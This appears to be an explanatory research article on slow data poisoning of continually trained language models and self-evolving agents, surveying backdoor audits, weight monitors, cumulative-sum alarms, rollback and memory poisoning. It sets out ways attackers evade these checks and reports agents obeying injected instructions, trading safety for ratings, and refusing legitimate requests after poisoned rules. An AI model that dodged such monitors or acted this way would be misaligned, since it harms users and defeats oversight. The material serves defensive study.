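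Keeping a running average for each user also depends on knowing who supplied the data. An attacker could abandon each account after a few ratings, long before its average showed anything suspicious, and text from the web often has no verified author. Storage would be a problem too, because a full running average contains one number for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, a developer would have to store 8 billion numbers per user or find a way to compress them.

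Hu and Duan argue that their linear results offer some insight into neural networks, which can behave almost linearly when training changes their weights only slightly. But they leave large networks and replay to future work. Their negative result probably applies to chatbots in one respect, since developers also have to distinguish poison from real changes in what users want. The reassuring calculation about ten examples in a million is less likely to apply, because it depends on the model learning an average. That doesn't fit Souly and colleagues' finding that backdoors require a nearly constant number of poisoned examples.

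Most of these guarantees also don't cover backdoors. Convergence means only that a model does well on ordinary data, without the trigger, so a model could converge as the theorems guarantee and still contain a working backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, unsolved problem.

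## What does a defense gain by remembering earlier rounds?

An attacker's push that looks like noise in one round can stand out when a developer compares a hundred rounds. Task-to-task verification compares successive rounds, while worker momentum uses more history by averaging each contributor's past proposals. A developer can also keep an old checkpoint, a running total of small changes, a set of older models, or a record of where the training data came from.

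### An old checkpoint as the baseline

Storing a fixed reference model is easy, since a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It's much harder to separate the effects of the poison from everything else the updated model has learned since the developer saved the reference.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares models by their answers. It audits a fine-tuned model for poison that affects a single task, for example by making the model always mention a certain country when it writes verse. The auditor has no trigger phrase to look for and knows neither the task nor the planted content.

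The audit starts with 141 candidate tasks. For each one, the base model and the fine-tuned model read the same prompts and partial answers, and the auditor measures how much their probabilities for the next word differ. The three tasks with the largest differences go on to a second test, in which each model writes 90 responses per task. The auditor then looks for a word or short phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and contains a word found in neither the prompt nor the base model's responses for that task.

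Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each had trained on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit named the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. It did much better on attacks that worked well. Among the Llama models, it named the correct task for 45 of the 53 that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, but for only 11 of the 55 with weaker attacks. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

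The method also shows why the reference has to stay fixed. Suppose a slow attack makes a phrase slightly more common each round, and the auditor uses the previous checkpoint as the base model. Once the phrase appears in 5% of that checkpoint's responses, there is a 99% chance that at least one of its 90 responses will contain it. The audit would then treat the phrase as old and ignore it, even if it eventually appeared in every response. With the original model as the base, the phrase would still count as new, and the audit would flag it when it reached 60%.

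Sun and colleagues audited only a single fine-tuning step, however, and a fixed reference probably becomes less useful as benign changes accumulate. In one experiment, they retrained 12 of the poisoned models with more varied benign data, using 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. The audit then named the correct task for at most two models, down from eight, because benign changes pushed the poisoned task out of the top three. Passing ten tasks to the second test brought the number back to eight but required 3.3 times as much response generation.

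An attacker can also evade the audit. Rotating the planted name among five aliases kept each alias below the 60% threshold. The audit would also usually miss an attack on a task outside its candidate list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

The audit is fast enough for short update cycles. Generating one model's responses for three tasks takes about seven minutes on a single H100 processor, and the developer can reuse the reference model's responses. False alarms may take up more time. If one clean checkpoint in 30 set off the alarm, a developer updating at Cursor's fastest pace would have to investigate nearly 60 false alarms a year.

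### Looking for the change in the weights

Comparing answers won't reveal a backdoor unless the test prompts contain its trigger, but the weights contain the change even if no one has used the trigger.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. They then use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output the most, and keep the top 20 for each of two weight matrices per layer. While the model is in use, a monitor records how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with each direction, and flags any input for which this value falls outside the range seen so far.

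Across nine backdoor setups, including models poisoned through RLHF, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered responses in eight and 67% in the other. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. The 67% result was probably due to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with different trigger words.

For a model that keeps training, the developer could subtract a fixed reference from every new checkpoint. This might miss a small change caused by poisoning, because the monitor follows only the largest changes, and after hundreds of rounds these may all come from benign learning. The amount of training data on a subject is a poor guide to whether the monitor will detect it. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined the open model OLMo, political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the sampled training data but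 matched none of the monitored directions, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and matched three.

The monitor's range is another weak point. After flagging an unusual input, the monitor widens the range to include it, so the next input with the same trigger may pass. An attacker might also widen the range gradually with harmless inputs, much as the boiling frog attack shifted a traffic detector's baseline.

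It may even be possible to read a trigger from the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a statistic that ranked part of the trigger first among all tokens in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The two models were small, with around 360 million weights each. An attacker who froze some layers during training and then filled them with other changes reduced the score to 0 of 16, but someone who only submits data can't freeze layers. It is still an open question whether a slowly poisoned model's trigger would stand out after hundreds of rounds of other changes.

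### Adding up small shifts

A developer can also keep a running total of how each round changes some measured behavior, such as the share of dangerous requests the model answers. The statistician E. S. Page published a simple way to do this in 1954, for monitoring industrial production. His method, the cumulative sum, is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the change measured in round t, and k is an allowance subtracted every round. If the model isn't drifting, subtracting k keeps bringing the total back to zero. If the model drifts upward by more than k per round, the total tends to grow until it sets off an alarm.

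Suppose ordinary changes are random with a standard deviation of 1, and poison adds 0.5 per round. An alarm that checks each round separately and goes off above 3 gives a false alarm about once in 740 rounds. With the poison, it goes off only when the random change exceeds 2.5, which takes about 161 rounds on average. A cumulative sum that subtracts an allowance of k = 0.25 each round and triggers an alarm at 8 has the same false-alarm rate. The poison adds 0.25 per round to this sum after the allowance, so without random changes the alarm would go off in round 32. With them, it takes about 29 rounds on average.

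| Push per round | Single-round alarm | Cumulative sum | Round in which the pushes add up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 rounds | 740 rounds | Never |
| 0.1 | 536 rounds | 260 rounds | 100 |
| 0.25 | 336 rounds | 84 rounds | 40 |
| 0.5 | 161 rounds | 29 rounds | 20 |
| 1 | 44 rounds | 11 rounds | 10 |

At Cursor's fastest pace, 161 rounds take 34 days and 29 rounds take six days. For a model released every three months, 29 rounds take more than seven years.

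The last column is less encouraging. Harm began at a distance of 10 in the earlier worked example, and in every row the pushes reach that distance before the average alarm if nothing pulls the model back. Lowering the alarm threshold from 8 to 4 would catch a push of 0.5 in about 13 rounds, in time to prevent the harm, but false alarms would then occur about once every 77 rounds.

An attacker who keeps the push below k mostly avoids detection. The allowance then removes more each round than the poison adds, so the alarm goes off only after a chance run of high readings. With a push of 0.1, the model reaches a distance of 10 in round 100, but the alarm takes about 260 rounds on average to go off. A smaller k would catch slower attacks, but the developer would have to raise the alarm level to avoid extra false alarms, which would delay the detection of faster attacks.

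Honest drift can cause false alarms. If users' changing habits moved the measured behavior by 0.5 per round, the alarm would go off about every 29 rounds without any attacker. The developer could subtract the expected drift from x(t), but would need an estimate that the attacker can't influence. An average of recent rounds would include the poison's effect, so subtracting it would gradually hide the attack from the alarm.

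A cumulative sum takes almost no storage, since it is one number for each behavior. But tracking more behaviors produces more false alarms. With 100 independent behaviors, there would be a false alarm every seven or eight rounds, or about every day and a half at Cursor's pace. Like any test of behavior, the sum also misses a backdoor if the test prompts lack the trigger.

These figures also assume that the model moves at random from round to round. If it moves smoothly and the noise comes only from the test, comparing it directly with a fixed reference detects poisoning much faster. A push of 0.5 per round would bring the average reading to 3 by round 6. Using four times as many test prompts would also help by halving the noise.

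### Letting models from different months vote

The defenses discussed so far try to detect an attack. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead try to limit what an attack can do, no matter how many examples the attacker adds. They assume that the attacker can't forge data's arrival date, so an attacker who starts in June can't plant anything dated May.

They describe an attack by two lengths of time:

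earliness = date data collection ends − date of the earliest poisoned example + 1

duration = date of the latest poisoned example − date of the earliest + 1

If an attacker was active for two months and stopped a year ago, the attack's duration is two months but its earliness is more than a year.

A defense called temporal aggregation trains a separate model on each period's data and combines the latest models' predictions by vote. With 24 monthly models, an attack that began eight months ago can have affected only the newest eight. Suppose 13 of the other 16 models classify a headline as politics and three as travel. Even if the attacker makes all eight newer models choose travel, politics still wins by 13 votes to 11.

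Training on more months of data can also prolong an attack's effect. If each monthly model trains only on the latest month, a six-month attack can affect six models. If each trains on the latest 12 months, the same attack can affect 17, because each poisoned month is in 12 training sets.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, sorted into 41 categories. A fixed language model turned each headline into 768 numbers, and each monthly model was a simple classifier that took those numbers as input. With 24 models trained on one month each, the guarantee covered a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees from the models' votes without running any attacks. Overall accuracy stayed close to the 54% of a single model trained on the latest month.

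The guarantees weaken as an attack goes on. After eight months, the attacker can have influenced eight of the 24 models, and after two years, all of them. With any fixed number of models, an attacker who never stops can eventually influence every one. Defeating the guarantee also takes the fewest poisoned examples when they are spread out, because the guarantee must hold even if a single bad example can take over the model trained on it. One example in each of 13 months could in theory control a majority of the votes, even though a million examples in one month would control only one.

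In practice, the design may protect against slow poisoning better than the theorem suggests. Each monthly model starts afresh, so it isn't trained on the poison from other months. An attacker who adds five examples per month gets only five into each model's training data, far short of the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. No one seems to have tested this. The protection would fail if the models shared a poisoned starting point, or if each one continued training from the last, as Composer does, because each model would then inherit the earlier poison.

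Voting is hard to apply to a chatbot because two good answers rarely use the same words. The models could vote on one word at a time, but running 24 large models for every answer would take a lot of computation. Wang and Feizi avoided most of this computation by running their shared language model only once per headline. Training adds little computation because the developer trains one new model per period and reuses the old ones.

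Older voters can also be out of date. A single classifier trained on the latest month sorted 59% of world news headlines correctly, compared with 26% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel headlines, including the older data raised accuracy from 52% to 62%.

### A limit that doesn't expire

The bounds that Bose and colleagues calculated handle long attacks better, because they limit the average damage over an endless series of updates.

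The proof uses a quantity λ that depends on the model's current state and works like a savings account. An attacker can build up λ in some rounds and spend it on extra damage in others. The developer looks for a λ and a constant C such that, in every state and for every example the attacker may choose,

damage this round ≤ C + λ(before) − average λ(after)

When the developer adds up this inequality over many rounds, each round's λ(after) cancels the next round's λ(before). Only the first and last values remain, and their effect on the average disappears as the number of rounds grows, so the long-run average damage can't exceed C.

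Suppose a model estimates a single number and moves a fraction η of the way toward each new measurement. The damage is its error e, and we choose λ = e/η. If an attacker supplies a share ε of the measurements and can overstate each by at most a, the calculation gives C = ε × a. In the earlier example, the attacker controlled ten measurements in a million and each could be off by at most 100, so the formula gives the same limit of 0.001.

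This defense doesn't need to store earlier rounds, because its proof covers every round of the attack in advance. Bose and colleagues used it to choose the learning rate and other settings for simple image classifiers, assuming that the attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data. None of the three attacks they tried exceeded the proven bound on damage.

The researchers also applied the method to a basic reward model that rated the helpfulness and correctness of chatbot answers. The model learned only a weighted sum of features from the pretrained language model BERT. This is the closest these bounds have come to a chatbot's training, and the researchers left deep networks to future work. The bound also assumes that the distribution of honest data doesn't change.

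### Records, delays and rollback

If poison gets through, the developer has to find out when it arrived and undo its effects. A provenance record makes this possible by storing where each training example came from, when it arrived, and which round used it. A developer who finds one poisoned example can look up everything else from the same account or website, across hundreds of rounds.

Dates alone can help an investigation. Wang and Feizi point out that their theorems also apply in retrospect, to data that may already contain poison. An investigator can use the votes to calculate the shortest attack that could have changed a given prediction, and then rule out attacks that began too recently or didn't last long enough.

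Delaying the use of new data would give filters more examples to compare. If an attacker submits five similar examples per round and the developer holds all new data for 50 rounds before training on it, the queue will contain 250 of them, and a clustering program will be more likely to detect the resemblance. At Cursor's fastest pace, that would mean a delay of more than ten days, and the feedback would be about answers from a model 50 versions old. The delay would presumably be less of a problem for a product that is updated less often.

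Rollback restores a checkpoint from before the attack, so the longer the attack goes unnoticed, the more learning is discarded. In the example with a push of 0.5, the cumulative sum would detect the attack after 29 rounds on average, so rolling back to the start of the attack would discard six days of learning at Cursor's pace, compared with 34 days for the single-round alarm. The cumulative sum also gives a rough estimate of how far to roll back, since the shift probably began soon after the total was last zero.

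The developer can retrain the restored checkpoint on clean data from the discarded rounds, but has to pay for that training again. User ratings are a particular problem because many of them concern answers the poisoned model wrote. If honest users accepted insecure code from it, retraining on their ratings could bring some of the bad behavior back.

Storage is a smaller expense. At Cursor's pace, a year of checkpoints for a model with 8 billion weights would take up about 28 terabytes. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint would reduce that to 2.8 terabytes, and a rollback would then go back at most nine extra rounds.

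Retraining also fails if the developer has found only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining examples can plant the same backdoor again. If an attacker added 1,000 examples over 200 rounds and 250 are enough to plant the backdoor, the developer has to find more than 750 of them. A slow attack makes them harder to find because they come from many rounds and perhaps many accounts.

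### Removing poison without retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the drawbacks of rollback by adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favorable conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights that classified film reviews. No method removed every type of poison or consistently matched a model retrained without the poisoned examples.

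The results depended heavily on the attack. One type of poison had reduced the image classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But the same approach usually failed against poison that made the classifier mislabel particular images. Reversing the training steps on the poisoned examples helped against those targeted attacks on images, but against the first type of poison it reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

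Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo, and tested both in simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of random clean ones, so there is more to undo. The second is that they move it in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more clean training doesn't undo that change. The second reason fits the language-model experiments in which backdoors survived training on clean data that didn't conflict with them.

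Other evidence is mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. *DUP* (2025), however, reports consistently better results than earlier defenses. It detects poisoned examples from a language model's internal activity, then trains a small set of added weights to remove the backdoor.

Training directly against a known trigger seems to work much better than general unlearning. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) worked with six language models of 1 to 8 billion weights that contained several backdoors, most of them planted by the researchers. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and trained the model to continue those texts normally. Twenty training steps, with about 200 triggered texts in total, were enough to remove it, while twenty steps on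 clean text removed none of the backdoors.

Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did training against triggers for upper or lower case. Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, since this might also remove an attacker's unknown backdoor. But the two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types, so a developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted couldn't tell whether the method had worked.

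An attacker can also target the removal of poisoned data. In *Hard to Forget* (2021), users submit carefully chosen data and later ask for its deletion, which makes certain unlearning methods take much longer to run. Someone who had contributed to hundreds of rounds could file such requests for months. Those methods were for simpler models than a chatbot, but any company that deletes user data on request would have to handle the requests while keeping the records it needs to trace an attack.

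## What happens in agents that learn from their own experience?

Records of outside data don't help much if a model learns from its own work. AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, can do this in two ways. In self-training, an agent attempts tasks, scores the results and updates its weights on them. Other agents keep their weights fixed and write notes, skills or rules after each task. When a similar task comes up, a search program adds the most relevant entries to the prompt.

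Both kinds of learning can make an agent less safe even if nobody attacks it.

### Self-training can weaken refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and solves them while a Python program checks the answers. The share of safe answers to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. In one model with 7 billion weights, it fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. On RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code, the same model refused 50 before self-training and one afterwards.

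The researchers also measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of self-training and found that it declined gradually. In one model, safety training afterwards raised the HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%.

The Absolute-Zero models initially gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) found a larger decline in three small chat models that started out safer, refusing 96% to 99% of dangerous requests. After 500 steps of self-training on reasoning tasks, they refused only 70% to 75%. Most of the loss, about 15 to 20 points, came in the first 200 steps.

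Friendly feedback can have a similar effect. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, showed a model a hint alongside each request, then trained it to answer the same way without the hint. Each updated model became the teacher for the next step. In one version, the hint was just the word "Excellent". The training used 20 dangerous requests, all of which the original model handled safely. Qwen3 14B's compliance with 440 other dangerous requests rose from 31% to as much as 97%, and Phi-4 14B's from 26% to 94%. The higher figures come from the point in training when the models scored worst on safety.

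In another version, the hints came from simulated users who were instructed to accept refusals and who praised the model's early ones. Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. This setup resembles the method described earlier that learns from a user's next message, so it is relevant to products that train on conversations. But all the training requests were dangerous, and such requests would be a small part of a real product's traffic. Harmless requests also caused the problem when the researchers selected them using a model that was already misaligned, but not when they were chosen at random.

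### Useful memories, less cautious agents

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested memory without changing the weights. Agents built on seven models stored workflows from harmless web or household tasks, then were given harmful ones. The table shows the attack success rate before and after the agents gained these memories. BrowserART contains 100 harmful browser tasks, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 test cases, and SafeAgentBench contributed 269 hazardous household tasks.

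| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% to 50% | 56.9% to 63.6% | 21.2% to 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% to 23% | 34.6% to 37.7% | 30.1% to 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% to 61% | 39.7% to 42.5% | 24.5% to 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% to 53% | 45.9% to 51.1% | 25.3% to 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% to 76% | 51.8% to 54.2% | 20.1% to 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% to 73% | 56.2% to 58.1% | 20.4% to 29.0% |
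| Qwen3-8B | 65% to 77% | 56.6% to 58.4% | 15.6% to 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose, and longer prompts weren't the main cause. In a second experiment, in which the agents added to their memories as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51%, but only to 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise in unsafe responses to memories that describe how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Reviewers examined the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fit this explanation. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, however, the memory had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. Some of the rise therefore reflects greater competence, because the agent had previously been unable to carry out the harmful task.

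When agents kept adding memories, unsafe behavior rose early and then stayed high. In a run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the rate of unsafe behavior on Agent-SafetyBench went from about 52% to 55%. The paper describes this as a continued decline in safety, but the difference is about 20 test cases, so chance may explain part of it. Retrieving more entries at a time made agents less safe. Storing examples of refusals made them safer, but they then failed harmless tasks more often.

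Memory can also change an agent suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The simulated customer wasn't an attacker, but a real attacker could have done the same thing in one conversation.

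### The clean baseline moves too

An agent's safety can decline without an attack, so a developer can't treat every decline as a sign of poisoning. Suppose the developer knows only that models lose 4.5 to 7.8 points on HarmBench after clean self-training, as in Shao and colleagues' results. If a model would have lost 4.5 points without an attack, an attacker could lower its score by another three and the total loss would still fall within that range. Repeated clean runs of the same model might give a narrower range, but a developer whose model learns from users has no clean copy of this month's data to use for those runs.

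The speed of clean drift may also change, which makes it hard to set the allowance in a cumulative sum. Liu and colleagues' models lost up to 0.1 points per step in the first 200 steps and roughly 0.02 to 0.03 afterwards. If a developer set the allowance at 0.08 to suit the early steps, an attacker could later add a loss of 0.05 points per step, or 15 points over 300 steps, without making the sum grow steadily.

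With a fixed minimum, a developer doesn't have to tell poison from genuine change, because the cause of the decline doesn't matter. For example, the developer could withhold any model that refuses fewer than 90% of dangerous requests. But all three of Liu and colleagues' models would have failed this test even without an attack, so the developer would first have to reduce the benign drift.

Liu and colleagues propose doing this by anchoring part of the model. They identify a small set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that appear to produce refusals. They then add a training penalty for moving those features away from their values in the original model. They report that this preserved safety better than rewarding safe answers did, with little loss of ability. With less benign drift, an attack on refusals should be easier to detect. The anchor would probably help less against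 an attack on something else, such as the security of the code the model writes, because the researchers chose the features for their role in refusals.

An attacker also needs a way to influence the data an agent learns from. Absolute-Zero uses no outside data, so an outsider would have little to poison. The risk is greater for agents that learn from users, websites or shared files.

### Correct experiences that teach the wrong lesson

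*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack by an ordinary user who can't edit the agent's memory. The user describes unusual problems, each with a method that works for that problem but not in general, and warns of terrible consequences if the agent doesn't use that method. When the agent reviews its recent experience, it turns these cases into a general rule.

In one example, the agent learned from trips that went wrong because nobody had checked the weather. It concluded that it must check the forecast before every booking, and later did so for a trip to an indoor business meeting. That only wastes time and money, but in a medical test, a similar rule led the agent to choose the most dangerous plausible diagnosis over the correct one.

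Wang and colleagues measured how often a bad rule affected later tasks. They also tested two defenses that act before the agent stores a rule. In one, the agent searches for a wider range of cases, and in the other, several agents debate whether the lesson is sound. These are the attack success rates for GPT-4o:

| Task | No defense | Search for wider cases | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 59% | 37% | 29% |
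| Medical questions | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| Tool use | 72% | 46% | 31% |

Checking for harmful or false content was less effective. A language-model auditor screened both the inputs and the stored memories, but the attack still succeeded on 40% of math tasks. Four other memory attacks, which contained more obviously bad material, succeeded less than 15% of the time. The attack also worked on a newer model, reducing the math accuracy of an agent built on GPT-5.4 from 99% to 29%.

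The stored rules lasted well, and the tool-use attack still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 further harmless queries. But the test conditions favored the attacker. Ten of the attacker's cases entered the agent's history before it formed its rules, and the threat model assumes that those rules then affect other sessions. If a product kept a separate memory for each user, the attack would mostly harm the attacker.

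The share of attacking cases in a batch matters most for slow poisoning. When Wang and colleagues mixed attacking cases with ordinary ones, the attack had little effect at low shares and became much stronger as the share approached 100%. An attacker who spread ten cases over ten large batches would therefore probably fail. However, some agents write a lesson after every task, so each batch contains one experience, and a single attacking case would make up the whole batch.

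### One episode was enough

One agent that learns from its own experience is Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a security system that examines harmful episodes and writes rules to prevent similar ones. Noor and Jiang (2026) tested it in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*.

The researchers hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly identified the harm. But the rule SED wrote was often too broad, treating any request to add or invite people as suspicious.

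Noor and Jiang repeated the experiment ten times with a Nemotron model, giving the agent five legitimate requests each time. With a clean memory, it completed all 50. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18 (36%), and it refused at least one request in every run. In a second batch of ten runs, it completed 52%. The agent still did unrelated tasks perfectly and blocked the original attack, so a developer who tested only its security would have found nothing wrong.

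Further poisoned episodes didn't make the rule broader, so a slow attack would have gained nothing. With continued harmless use, the agent's success rate recovered to about 60% to 65%, but the rule remained in memory.

These tests also favored the attacker. Before the poisoning, the memory held little besides the lesson from one ordinary attack. The attack only worked if the agent obeyed the hidden instruction, since otherwise there was no harmful episode to learn from. Three other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the instructions, which stopped the attack at the outset.

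SED could make the same mistake without an attacker. It sometimes judged that a legitimate action, such as adding a colleague, was harmful and wrote a rule against it. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happened.

The main remedy is to test each new rule before storing it. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule might block, and SED narrows the rule if it seems too broad. This raised the success rate from 52% to 88%, while giving SED one matching example of acceptable behavior raised it to 82%. In some of the remaining failures, the rule correctly allowed the request but the agent still refused it.

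Another self-learning defense was much harder to poison. *Membrane* (2026) reports a test in which the system first learned from 80 clean examples and then received feedback that was 20% malicious. The attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The system retrieved the poisoned entries at most 7.5% of the time, and a second check removed at least a third of those it retrieved.

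### Text memories compared with weights

A stored entry affects the agent only if the agent retrieves it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent retrieved three entries at each step, so one poisoned entry among a million could make up a third of the retrieved entries if it closely matched the task. Other entries on the same subject can displace it, so rare subjects are probably more vulnerable, as they are in training data. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) likewise predicts that attacks will succeed less often as correct memories about a subject accumulate.

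A poisoned entry can also stay inactive for a long time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports planting a false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate test that tracked attacks from planting to later behavior, attacks on the model's general behavior succeeded 41% to 74% of the time on related requests but at most 1% of the time on unrelated ones. Attacks on an agent's actions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related requests and at most 5% of the time on unrelated ones. A developer who tested such an agent every week might find nothing until a related request came up.

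An attacker who targets memory may therefore not need to build up an effect gradually, as they would with weights. Spreading the attack over a longer period could still help by allowing more attempts. If each independent attempt had a 2% chance of storing a harmful rule, 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of storing at least one.

The defender has advantages too, because anyone with access to the memory can read it, check when each entry arrived and delete the bad ones. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a developer can reverse changes to text but can't precisely undo changes to the weights. Deleting one memory also leaves the others in place, unlike a rollback.

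A developer can also find which memory caused a problem by removing entries one at a time and rerunning the task. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that this takes one complete rerun for every retrieved entry. It also cites an attack that combines individually harmless fragments. Removing single entries could miss the cause if two entries were each enough to produce the problem.

Deleting the original memory entry may not undo its effects. If an agent has already turned ten misleading cases into a general rule, the rule will remain after the cases are deleted. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad memory. There may not even be a bad entry to delete, since *MemForm* (2026) includes forms of poisoning that work by influencing which experiences the agent keeps or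 the order in which it learns from them.

A scanner can miss poison even when the agent's memory is readable. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that updates itself. All 40 persisted in the part of the system that learns automatically, and Hermes's security scanner blocked only one on that route.

Some agents may store memories and later train on the work they did with them. Lin and colleagues warn that a poisoned memory can then corrupt the training signal. After that training, deleting the memory would no longer remove its effect, because the agent would have learned the behavior in its weights.

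## How should a simulation test a defense against slow poisoning?

Nobody seems to have tested whether per-round defenses catch slow poisoning in a language model. A simple test would be to train copies of one model on data streams that differ only in the poison, and compare how well each defense protects them.

### Four streams and three defenses

Suppose researchers fine-tune an open model with 8 billion weights for 60 rounds of 20,000 examples each. The first ten rounds are clean, so that a defense can learn how much ordinary updates vary. The attacker can add poison during the next 40 rounds. The last ten are clean, to show how long any effect lasts. The attacker has 400 poisoned examples, and each one replaces a benign example on the same subject, so every round stays the same size.

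| Stream | Poison |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| One dose | 400 examples in a single round |
| Even | 10 examples in each of the 40 rounds |
| Gaps | 50 examples in every fifth round |

The researchers train a model on each stream with no defense, with a per-round defense and with a cross-round defense. Both defenses should use the same measurement, such as the share of dangerous requests the model answers. The per-round defense compares this share with the previous checkpoint's, while the cross-round defense compares it with a fixed reference model's. The researchers should use separate clean runs to set both defenses to the same false-alarm rate, since a more sensitive defense would catch more attacks with either baseline. Any difference in their results then comes from the choice of baseline.

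| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Even and clean, no defense | Whether small doses add up at all |
| Even and one dose, no defense | Whether spreading the poison makes it stronger or weaker |
| Gaps and even, no defense | Whether pauses help or hurt the attack when each dose is larger |
| Even and one dose, per-round defense | Whether spreading the poison gets it past the defense |
| Per-round and cross-round defense, even stream | What the defense gains from earlier rounds |
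| Each defense and no defense, clean stream | What the defense costs when there is no attack |

The runs without a defense should come first, because any defense would look perfect against an attack that doesn't work. If 400 poisoned examples have no effect in the even stream, the researchers need to use more before they can test anything else.

The timing of the single dose also matters. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, and they had no good explanation. A dose in round 11 also has 49 rounds to fade, whereas the even stream's last dose has only ten. Running the one-dose stream twice, once with the poison in round 11 and once with it in round 50, would help separate the effect of spreading out the poison from the effect of timing.

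Each run needs several repeats, and these should vary the order of the data, not only the random seed. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated self-driving software on seven groups of driving scenarios, one after another. One planner scored 0.82 in simulated driving before the updates. After updates with one method, it scored 0.32 and 0.36 with two different seeds, but 0.78 when the groups came in reverse order. The poisoning experiment should therefore use a different order of benign data in each repeat, and the same order across all streams within a repeat.

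Five repeats would make 75 runs, counting the one-dose stream twice. At 500 tokens per example, training would take very roughly 1,500 hours on a single H100 processor, which many university groups could afford. But five repeats would give only a rough estimate of how often a defense misses the attack. If it caught the attack all five times, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

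### A clean stream that changes

Without a clean stream, it's easy to blame poison for the effects of ordinary training. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, Llama's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with no poison, it fell to 50%. (Part of the drop came from trouble with the multiple-choice format.)

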